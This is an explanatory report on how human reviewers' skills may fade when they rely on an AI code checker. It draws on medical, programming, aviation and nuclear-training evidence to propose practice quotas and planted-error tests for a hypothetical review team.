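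The results from examinations with AI give some support to this doubt. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Fewer adenomas among the patients, or more hurried doctors, would lower detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it.

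They also note that rates fell most at the clinics where they started highest, as one would expect if those clinics had just had a good few months. That might explain the differences between clinics, but it explains the overall fall only if the starting period was unusually good across the clinics as a whole. The researchers replied to the letters by calling their study hypothesis-generating and asking for proper trials.

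*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is a Norwegian follow-up that tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
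|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but an odds ratio of about 0.8 would fit both studies. The evidence for the less experienced group is weaker because some of those doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had gained experience in the meantime, which could hide a loss of skill.

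Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any bad habit had time to fade. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The results may also differ because the Norwegian study ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm. The Polish doctors may have missed mainly small polyps, since the average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same.

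If the timing explanation is right, a review team should worry less about reviewers forgetting their skills and more about mixing assisted and unaided review. A team that reviews some changes with AI findings and some without resembles the Polish clinics, and its reviewers might carry habits from assisted reviews into unaided ones.

### Learning with an AI assistant

The evidence on never acquiring a skill is stronger because it includes a randomised experiment on programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

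The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. (The reported figure is 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is 15%.) The group was not significantly faster either, because some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

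The gap in scores between people working with and without AI was largest on the debugging questions, which asked them to find and diagnose errors, and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to resolve them alone. Developers with seven or more years of coding experience also scored lower on average with AI than without it.

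Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
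| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The first and last groups both let the AI write the code, and differed mainly in whether they tried to understand it afterwards. The third group worked most like a developer who sends each draft to an AI checker and applies its corrections, and it learned the least. But the groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so the table doesn't prove that a weak learner would improve by copying them.

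The experiment measured learning over about an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards. It did not test whether people lose skills they already have, and its participants wrote code rather than reviewing it. They used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less from an agent that does the work without detailed questions. In the invented team, the result matters most for reviewers who have never worked without the checker. They may read hundreds of changes and still not learn to diagnose errors, because the AI has already dealt with most of them.

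Their pilot studies suggest that telling people not to use AI may not be enough to measure unaided work. In the first, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, with stricter instructions, about 25% did. The researchers moved to another platform where they could check screen recordings.

### Which skills fade

Researchers have studied skill loss in aviation for longer than in any field that uses AI. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but were much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

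Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. Even so, the group handled the aircraft fairly well. During the arrival, the pilots strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying by hand and in 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

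The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying. Without the computer that normally navigates, seven of the 16 misplaced the point for abandoning a landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant navigation error. They still knew how to operate the old navigation equipment, but they made errors because they did not keep checking where they were and what came next.

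The researchers also switched off the warnings that report faulty instruments and then introduced faults. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not investigate. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots never looked at the other altimeters, and all five flew off their assigned altitude. Reviewers can fail in the same way if they notice that a change removes a condition but approve it without finding out why the condition was there.

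Some pilots had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors, so the researchers suggested that people keep these skills by actively following what the automation does. That is only a correlation among 16 people. The study also had no earlier test for comparison, so it shows that the pilots were weak at these tasks but not whether their skills had declined.

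Research on training in general shows the same contrast. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on how much people retain when they stop using a skill. The loss grew from almost nothing immediately after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. At that point, the average person would score below about 92% of people who had just finished training. People lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks that demand accuracy than at those that demand speed. Review is a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so it is among the more vulnerable kinds.

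A team can't use these figures to predict when its reviewers will need a refresher. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship with the length of the break. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which covered short breaks. All this research also concerns people who stopped using a skill altogether. Reviewers with an AI checker still read code every day, so they should lose less, except perhaps in the kinds of diagnosis that the checker now does for them.

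### Does more automation make failures worse?

Separate research examines how people perform when automation fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis and found that more automation improved people's performance while the system worked but worsened it when the system failed. The harm was most likely once the system moved from analysing information to selecting actions. For an AI checker, that is roughly the step from marking suspicious lines to recommending approval.

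Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later looked for this trade-off among professional operators doing realistic work in a simulated nuclear control room and did not find it. Onnasch and her co-authors replied that the study had no proper measure of routine performance and may have been too small to detect the effect.

If the difference is real, expertise is a likely reason. Many laboratory experiments use people who have just learned an artificial task and have little to fall back on when the automation stops. Control-room operators know their plant, have written procedures and work in crews, so they may recover quickly even if their attention has drifted. Reviewers are more like these operators when they are experienced, have time to spare and can ask a colleague, and more like the laboratory participants when they are alone with an unfamiliar change and a long queue.

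Neither result provides much evidence about lost skill. Such experiments usually last hours or days, so they mainly measure attention and awareness of the situation. Regulators require nuclear operators to practise and take tests, so good results from these operators do not show that skill would survive without practice.

### The study that review still lacks

Gan and Gan report that, as of September 2026, nobody had measured how people's ability to detect a particular kind of error changes over the long run when they work with an automated checker. No long-run measurement of unaided code or document review seems to exist, and the studies above can only suggest what such a measurement would show.

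Research on code review has mostly measured what reviewers do, and the results conflict. *Habituation at the Gate* found that reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents' changes. Agarwal and colleagues found that people became less willing to merge such changes unread. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share merged without any human review fell from more than 50% towards the 14% typical of human-written changes. Neither result shows whether the reviewers could have found the errors without help.

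Gan and Gan propose a randomised staggered rollout, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge design. Suppose that a company has 12 teams like the invented one and none of them has an AI checker yet. The study could run as follows:

1. Every reviewer examines a set of changes without AI. Some contain known errors, which the researchers can plant if there are too few natural ones. This gives the baseline.
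2. The company draws lots for the order in which teams get the checker. Three teams start every four months, so all 12 have it after a year.
3. The researchers record how much each team relies on the checker and how much practice and training its reviewers get.
4. At every stage, all reviewers take another test without the checker, on comparable changes they have not seen before.
5. The researchers compare teams that have had the checker for different lengths of time, and allow for anything that changed across the whole company.

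The random order deals with the main weakness of the Polish study. If the company's workload doubles in the spring, it doubles for teams with and without the checker. Gan and Gan would also assign extra training at random. If the training prevented a decline, that would suggest that lost practice causes such declines.

Gan and Gan calculate that a test needs 100 faulty and 100 sound changes to measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. At 30 minutes per change, reading them would take 100 hours, which is too much for one person but only ten hours each if the invented team's ten reviewers share the work. If the team's d′ fell from 2.0 to 1.5 between two such tests, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.35, so the fall could easily be chance. The same average fall across 12 teams would be hard to dismiss as chance, because the standard error would shrink to about 0.1. A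 single team can therefore contribute data to a study of many teams, but its own results can't substitute for that study.

Gan and Gan also expect the design to separate lost skill from reduced effort. The random order alone can't do that, because using the checker might make people try less hard even on a test without it. As the Norwegian study suggests, the researchers could take the checker away from a few teams for some weeks and then test them again. A habit of looking less closely should fade in that time, while a lost skill would probably take longer to return.

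A company also has to measure its reviewers' baseline skill before its teams start using the checker. The invented team didn't do this. It can still test its reviewers without AI now and track any later decline, but it won't learn how much skill they had already lost.

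## Set how much unaided review each person does

The invented team has to set its reviewers' hours now, without knowing how much skill they have lost or how fast they are losing it. They already review 100 changes a week unaided, before they see the AI's findings. But these are only the changes that remove or rewrite existing behaviour, and AI has already fixed the errors it could find in them. A reviewer who reads nothing else unaided will rarely have to find an ordinary logic error or work out why a job fails under load. So the team has to decide how much more unaided review each person should do, and on which changes.

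### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan built a model of this decision. It works with the square of d′, because the squares add up when people combine independent sources of evidence about an error:

d′² = baseline + human skill + AI checker

The baseline is what people can tell without training in the task, for instance from simple tests. Human skill is what training and practice add to this baseline. The checker adds nothing when it stops working.

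In one of their examples, the three parts are 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25. They sum to 8.96, and d′ is the square root of that sum, 2.99. If the organisation accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, people and the checker together find 91% of errors. Without the checker, the sum is 2.71 and d′ is 1.65, so people find 50% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

Evidence has diminishing returns in this model, so the better the checker, the less an organisation gains from skilled reviewers while the checker is working. Giving one unit of trained skill to people who have none raises their detection rate from 13% to 30% with no checker, from 47% to 59% with the weakest checker Gan and Gan consider, and from 99.1% to 99.4% with the best one.

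Skill also costs money to keep. In the simulation it shrinks by 15% per period. The organisation can replace it with training, or by leaving some routine work to people, who do it more slowly than AI. Managers know that skill fades, and they choose whatever minimises the combined cost of upkeep and missed errors. The checker is out of action in 20% of periods. Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in their checker:

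| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human skill, in units of d′² | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection one period later | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

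These numbers come from a model, not real organisations, and Gan and Gan chose its parameters for illustration. In the table, the checker fails after working for a long time, which is the worst case for skill.

Over the long run, including interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Letting skill lapse is therefore the right choice for it if only the average matters, but not if it must never fall below some detection rate. Keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors during any interruption would add about 15% to its costs and nothing to the costs of the other two organisations.

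An organisation that doesn't bear the full harm from missed errors has less reason to maintain its reviewers' skill. In the model, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm and uses the middle checker lets skill drop to 0.57, so its reviewers find 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. A software company may be in this position if its customers suffer most of the damage when it loses their records.

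### From a detection target to a reserve

To set a minimum, the organisation first chooses the share of errors that people must find without the checker and the share of sound items they may wrongly reject. The required sensitivity is

d′* = z(1 − α) + z(1 − ε)

where α is the accepted false-alarm rate and ε is the share of errors that people may miss. A target of 90% detection at 5% false alarms gives 1.645 + 1.282, or 2.926 before rounding. The square of that is 8.56. After subtracting the baseline of 0.25, people need 8.31 units of skill, about 3.4 times what the organisation with the middle checker has.

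Accepting more false alarms for a while lowers the requirement. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the same target takes 4.26 units. The organisation with the best checker could raise its detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5% to 50.6% without reviewers becoming more skilled. Reviewers would reject more sound work, but that may be tolerable for a few weeks.

Skill also has to last until help arrives. Suppose that people lose 10% of it per period and that new training first counts four periods after the checker fails. A team that starts with exactly the required amount, 1, will have 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 in the three periods that follow, so it misses its target from the second period on. To meet the target throughout, it has to start with

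reserve = requirement × q^−(L−1)

where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training counts. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) With q = 0.9 and L = 4, the multiplier is 0.9⁻³, or 1.372. At a loss of 15% per period it would be 1.63. Training that is already under way reduces the reserve, and so does manual checking during the interruption if it keeps people in practice.

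The multiplier applies to the skill part of d′², not to d′ itself. For the 90% target, the reserve is 8.31 × 1.372, or 11.4 units. People with that much skill have a d′ of 3.41. They find 96% of errors at first and just meet the 90% target in the fourth period.

Suppose that the invented team's reviewers have an unaided d′ of 2.0, the value assumed earlier, and the same baseline of 0.25. They have 3.75 units of skill. At 5% false alarms they would find 64% of errors, so a 90% target is out of reach. The team settles for 75% detection at 20% false alarms:

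| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Required d′ | 0.842 + 0.674 | 1.52 |
| Required skill | 1.52² − 0.25 | 2.05 |
| Reserve, with 10% loss and a four-period lag | 2.05 × 1.372 | 2.81 |
| Skill the team has | 2.0² − 0.25 | 3.75 |

The team has more than it needs. To stay at 2.81, its reviewers have to regain the 10% they lose each period, which is 0.28 units. The number of practice hours they need per period is 0.28 divided by the skill that one hour of practice adds. But the team doesn't know how much skill an hour adds, and no long-run study of reviewers has measured how fast they lose it. Any quota is a guess until the team has tested its reviewers several times and can use the model to calculate the hours.

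### Where the model could be wrong

The model's most important assumption is that a better checker makes skill less valuable. Some tools make skill more valuable. If the checker lists the accounts that the old and new deletion jobs treat differently, the list is of little use to someone who has never heard of a legal hold, but it may be all that an experienced reviewer needs. Skill and the checker are then complements, and an organisation that buys a better checker has a reason to train its people more. Gan and Gan acknowledge this and suggest measuring how much the checker adds to d′² for weaker and stronger reviewers. A larger gain for the stronger ones would point to complementarity.

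Complementarity can also arise in their equations. If the organisation allows very few false alarms (under about 2.3%) and people and checker together find less than half of the errors, more evidence of either kind makes the other kind more useful. The main result still holds if the checker finds at least half of the errors with only the baseline evidence.

The squares can be added only if people and the checker make mistakes independently. On CRBugBench, bugs that were hard for people tended to be hard for agents too. When their mistakes overlap, the model overestimates how much they find together, but not how much people find alone.

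The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. The invented team needs almost no reserve for an outage that lasts an afternoon, because it can stop merging. Gan and Gan agree that the required reserve may be small or zero if an organisation can safely wait or has another way to check. In the deletion job, however, the checker was running normally and approved the change, so nobody knew that a person was the only remaining safeguard. A new AI model that no longer detects some kind of error could leave reviewers in this position for months.

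It therefore makes sense to apply the model to one class of error at a time. The team's checker found 28 of 30 faults in the logic of changed lines but only 4 of 10 dropped requirements. Because it misses most dropped requirements, reviewers need their own skill at finding them every week, almost as much as they would in the interruption case. The case for practising on ordinary logic errors is weaker. It rests on the chance that the checker gets worse at them, and on Bainbridge's argument that people need the easy parts of a job to stay competent at the hard parts.

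### Does a short return to manual work help?

A practice quota might also make reviewers more attentive when they go back to working with AI. The best evidence for this is *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). As in Parasuraman's 1993 flight simulation, volunteers had to notice when the automatic monitoring of the engine gauges failed, while also doing other tasks. They worked for three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everybody took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did. In the control groups, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

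All the groups noticed few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had taken over the gauges detected significantly more failures than before, even though the task was automated again. Forty minutes is too short to forget a skill, so the manual work probably restored their attention or their feel for how the gauges behaved. The experiment therefore supports unaided review more as a remedy for inattention than for lost skill.

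A later experiment did not find the lasting benefit. For the doctoral dissertation *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) had 54 students work through four 25-minute sessions. Half took manual control for five minutes at a time, with about 20 minutes of automation in between. They detected more malfunctions and reacted faster during the manual periods, but the improvement did not carry over once the automation resumed. Five minutes may have been too short. The team shouldn't count on its quota of unaided review to improve assisted review, and should justify the hours by the practice alone.

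### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

Two industries already require a minimum amount of practice. Under *Licenses*, a subpart of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear power reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in that role each calendar quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under the direction of a qualified operator before resuming, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

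Operators also take a practical test every year. They must practise certain events annually, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and others every two years. They can use a simulator for what they don't do at the plant. If an evaluation clearly shows that an operator needs accelerated retraining, the plant has to offer it.

The minimum for airline pilots is lower. *Pilot qualification*, in the same Code of Federal Regulations, requires three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days, and those made in approved simulators count. *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, in the magazine Flying, explains that pilots who miss this requirement can return only under the supervision of a check airman, a pilot authorised to examine others. They must handle an engine failure on takeoff and fly an instrument approach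 to the lowest authorised limits. Requiring a number of takeoffs and landings does little to maintain the skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest, such as keeping track of position and investigating a faulty instrument.

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA had not determined whether manual flying had increased. Officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed their own data on how much pilots used the autopilot.

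Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of those allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. The auditors also examined simulator programmes for new pilots, and none set a minimum time for manual flying. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

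Asking people how much they practise isn't enough to show whether they have kept their skills. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, depending on the manoeuvre, below the FAA's standard of 4. The pilots may have overstated how much they practised, or they may have done the wrong kind of practice.

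The FAA has since added manually flown departures and arrivals to the simulator training it requires, and airlines had until 2019 to comply. In 2022 it issued *Flightpath Management*, which recommends practices to operators but isn't binding. In a draft of it, the FAA warned that pilots might not be getting enough manual flying to cope when they suddenly have to take control, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*.

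Gan and Gan suggest that review teams borrow three elements from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection target instead of on hours. The seven shifts in the reactor rules come to 56 hours a quarter, but a software team can't use that figure to decide how much unaided checking its reviewers need, because running a reactor and reading code are such different work.

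### A quota of 20 hours for the invented team

The team could start by spending a tenth of its review time on unaided review, which is 20 of 200 hours a week, or two hours per person. In that time, each person can review three changes, spending 30 minutes reading each one and 10 minutes comparing the result with the AI's findings or the known outcome. Suppose two of the ten reviewers are juniors who have never worked without the checker.

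| | Each person reads unaided per week | Changes in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experienced reviewers | Two current changes and one past change | 24 | 16 |
| Two juniors | Three past changes, graded by difficulty | 6 | 4 |
| All | | 30 | 20 |

Software should draw the current changes at random from all 1,000, so that reviewers get easy ones as well as hard ones. The easy ones show them what sound code looks like in each part of the product, which they need to know to notice something odd. A random draw also stops a busy manager from choosing whatever is quickest to read. The reviewer should see each change as the author first submitted it, before AI has corrected anything. This practice is for the errors that the checker handles, and they would otherwise already be gone.

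Current changes alone would give reviewers too little practice on serious errors. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who reads two current changes a week will encounter a serious error about once every six months. If half of the past changes contain a known serious error and the others are sound, each experienced reviewer will also encounter one of these errors every two weeks, and can't assume that a given change contains an error. The team collected 60 such errors when it mapped what its checker misses. If it keeps 30 for testing, the other 30 will last an experienced reviewer more than a year. People who remember the original incident should get a different case.

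Reviewing past changes also gives people better feedback, which Bainbridge considered essential for building this kind of knowledge. Reviewers can compare their judgement of a past change with the fix and the incident report, but for a current change they have only the AI's findings. If they and the AI both miss the same error, they won't find out right away. When an error surfaces later, the team should tell whoever reviewed the change.

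#### Graded cases for juniors

Juniors could begin with past changes that contain one fault in the edited lines, then move on to changes that break code elsewhere, and finally to changes that leave out a requirement. After the first few cases, some of the changes should contain no faults. The junior writes down what is wrong, why it happens and how to fix it before seeing the original fix. Juniors work without AI until then because, in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who kept asking the assistant to repair their code learned the least. If two of a junior's three weekly cases contain a serious error, the 30 cases with serious errors will last 15 weeks. The junior can then join the experienced reviewers' schedule.

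The evidence for this plan is indirect. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which medical trainees who practised deliberately on simulators did better at specific skills than those with traditional clinical training. They add that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work. Practice on known faults also doesn't prepare people for unknown ones, although Bainbridge noted that a simulation can present a rare event known to the trainer but not the trainee. The final cases should therefore include kinds of error the junior has not seen, with no hint of what to look for.

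#### Rotation and supervised return

The team should rotate the practice changes so that over a few months each person reads unaided in every major part of the code. The riskiest changes should go to someone who knows the files well, because a newcomer's practice isn't worth a missed error there. The quota has to include the senior people whom reviewers call when they are unsure. Bainbridge pointed out that a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge can't take over either.

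A full quarter's quota is 39 changes. A reviewer who completes fewer than 20, because of leave or other work, could read their next ten changes alongside a second reviewer before approving anything alone. This would take about five hours of the second reviewer's time, far less than the 40 hours for reactor operators. The figures of 20 and ten are arbitrary, and the team should adjust them if returning reviewers do clearly better or worse than their colleagues.

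The review tool can count these readings automatically, since it saves each judgement before it reveals the AI's findings. The team should use that count instead of the schedule or people's own estimates. The count doesn't prove that a reading was unaided, because a reviewer can paste the code into another AI system. Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI despite strict instructions not to. Reviewers have less reason to use AI during these readings if managers don't rate them on practice results.

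#### What the quota costs

Practicing unaided review on current changes adds little risk for users. The reviewer sees the AI's findings afterwards, so errors that only the AI catches still get fixed before the change merges. Some risk remains if reviewers read less carefully because they know the findings will follow. Merges also take longer, so urgent repairs should be exempt from the draw.

The larger loss is the reading that the team gives up. Its unaided reviews of the 100 changes that remove or rewrite behaviour take 67 hours a week at 40 minutes each, which leaves 133 hours for everything else. If the quota comes out of those 133 hours, the team has time to review 40 fewer ordinary changes. But about 14 of the practice changes are current ordinary changes, so the team reads only about 26 fewer. After the AI's fixes, 0.31% of ordinary changes contain a serious error. If reviewers would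 have found half of those errors, the team misses one it would have caught about every six months.

Taking the time from the 100 riskier changes would be much worse. Twenty hours covers 30 of them. Their error rate is 2.8%, and reviewers find 77% of the errors, so the team would catch about two fewer errors every three weeks. If a deadline reduces review time, the team should first cut the practice hours rather than those reviews, and make up the practice within the quarter.

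The team can change the quota once it has results from several unaided tests. If skill stays well above the reserve of 2.81 units, the team can try a quota of 15 hours and see whether skill holds steady. If skill falls, the team can add hours, but it should first check which errors people now miss. More practice on logic errors may not help someone who no longer asks why an old condition existed.

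## Test reviewers with planted errors and audit what nobody read

The invented team needs to know which serious errors still get through before it can adjust its practice quota or any other part of its division of work. Its ordinary records don't reliably show this, because an error that both the checker and the reviewer miss looks like a sound change until it does damage. The team can plant known errors and count how many of those errors the reviewers find. It can also closely examine a random sample of the changes that nobody read, and ask people to explain work they have approved.

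### What airports learned from planted threats

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts the X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that a message appears when the screener spots the projected threat, misses it, or raises an alarm over a bag that has none. At many European airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

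*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of these scores at one airport, from 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projections. The software projected threats onto 2.9% of the images. The paper compares the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, with about 1.5 times the odds of passing for each standard deviation in score. But the real items were harder to find, and screeners caught only 79% of them. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or tracking them over time, than for estimating the share of real errors they catch.

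One person's score is also noisy. It took roughly 100 projections per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. For decisions that affect an individual, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 projections. The number needed grew over the years because nearly everyone was scoring close to the maximum. A code reviewer who reads 40 changes a week, of which 2.9% contain a planted error, would need more than a year and a half to encounter 100. The invented team should use its results to judge the team as a whole, not to rate individuals.

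Planted threats also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images, and 34% had a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats. Code reviewers might similarly recognize a planted error because it comes from an unfamiliar account or is written in a style that nobody on the team uses.

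Planting errors can improve detection as well as measure it, but perhaps only for errors like the planted ones. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for two rare letters. When the researchers added displays that contained one of the letters, people found more of that letter in the ordinary displays but no more of the other. Searching for letters is very different from reviewing code, but a team that plants only logic errors still shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing dropped requirements.

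### How to plant errors safely

The classes should come from the organisation's list of serious errors and from the map of what its checker misses. Gan and Gan point out that such a test measures detection only of the classes planted. Half of the errors the invented team's checker missed were dropped or unstated requirements, so about half of the planted errors should be too. The team could plant them as follows:

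1. **Start with a sound change.** Someone who knows the code checks a current change thoroughly and gets it ready to merge.
2. **Put one error into a copy.** The planter re-creates a past error or removes a requirement, then confirms that the copy still passes the build and tests. The AI checker runs on the copy as usual, and the team keeps its real output.
3. **Block the copy from release.** The planter enters it on a list that reviewers can't see. The merge system refuses anything on that list, no matter who has approved it.
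4. **Score the review.** The reviewer has to identify the planted error, because an objection to something else in the copy doesn't count. The test also includes sound changes, and an unjustified objection to one of them is a false alarm. A second person should confirm that it is unjustified, since the reviewer may have found a real error.
5. **Reveal the error and discard the copy.** This happens as soon as the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The sound version then merges. Each week, someone other than the planter accounts for every copy on the list.

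The kind of airport software that Buser and colleagues studied can't complete the fourth step. Many of the alarms at that airport were for bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids, so the researchers had no false-alarm rate and could not calculate d′.

One planted change per reviewer per week would take the invented team five hours and make up about one in 40 of the changes it reads, close to the airport's rate. For documents, whoever plants the error should work on a copy outside the live system. Otherwise, a clinic could send a patient a message with a wrong dose because somebody forgot to withdraw a test.

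### Would planted errors destroy trust?

Planted errors may seem likely to cause the loss of trust that Bainbridge expected from deliberate computer failures. She cited a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

Her objection applies if a team fakes failures of its AI checker. Reviewers who see fake approvals of errors that the checker normally catches will learn to recheck work that doesn't need it. The procedure above avoids this because reviewers judge the change before seeing any AI output in an unaided review, and see the checker's real output in an assisted one. They will still encounter its real failures more often than in ordinary work, so the team should also publish the checker's measured error rate.

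Seeing automation fail can make people rely on it more sensibly. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that reported and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss two of ten faults during training. The first time it missed a fault after training, 80% of those who had only been warned missed the fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. The groups were about equal at the next miss, presumably because those who had only been warned had learned from the first one.

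The students who had seen the aid miss faults checked the system more often when the aid reported nothing wrong, but they relied on its diagnoses as much as the other students did. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about three quarters of the students in both groups followed it. A fifth of those who followed it had looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong. This was a small experiment with students, but it suggests that a team should test reviewers on both kinds of checker failure, using faulty changes that the checker approves and sound changes that it wrongly flags.

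Reviewers also need to trust their managers. The team should tell them that it plants errors, though not when, and should keep the results out of pay and promotion decisions.

### Comparing people with and without the AI

Planted errors in the weekly queue measure how reviewers perform under normal conditions, when errors are rare and time is short. Measuring d′, their ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones, takes a separate test with many more errors. If a reviewer's measured d′ is 2.0 on Gan and Gan's 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the true value probably lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Increasing the sound cases to 400 reduces the standard error from about 0.25 to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases when false alarms are rare. The invented team has set aside 30 past errors for testing, so it needs 70 planted errors to reach 100.

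To find out what the AI contributes, the team needs two tests of this size, one with the checker's findings and one without. It should assign cases to the two at random so that neither is harder. At 30 minutes per case, the two tests take 200 hours, a full week of the team's review time, or about four hours a week over a year. The checker also has to judge the same cases by itself. Suppose the results are:

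| | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without AI | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| AI checker alone | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Both, if their evidence were independent and reviewers used all of it | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Reviewers with AI, as measured | 2.3 | 5.3 |

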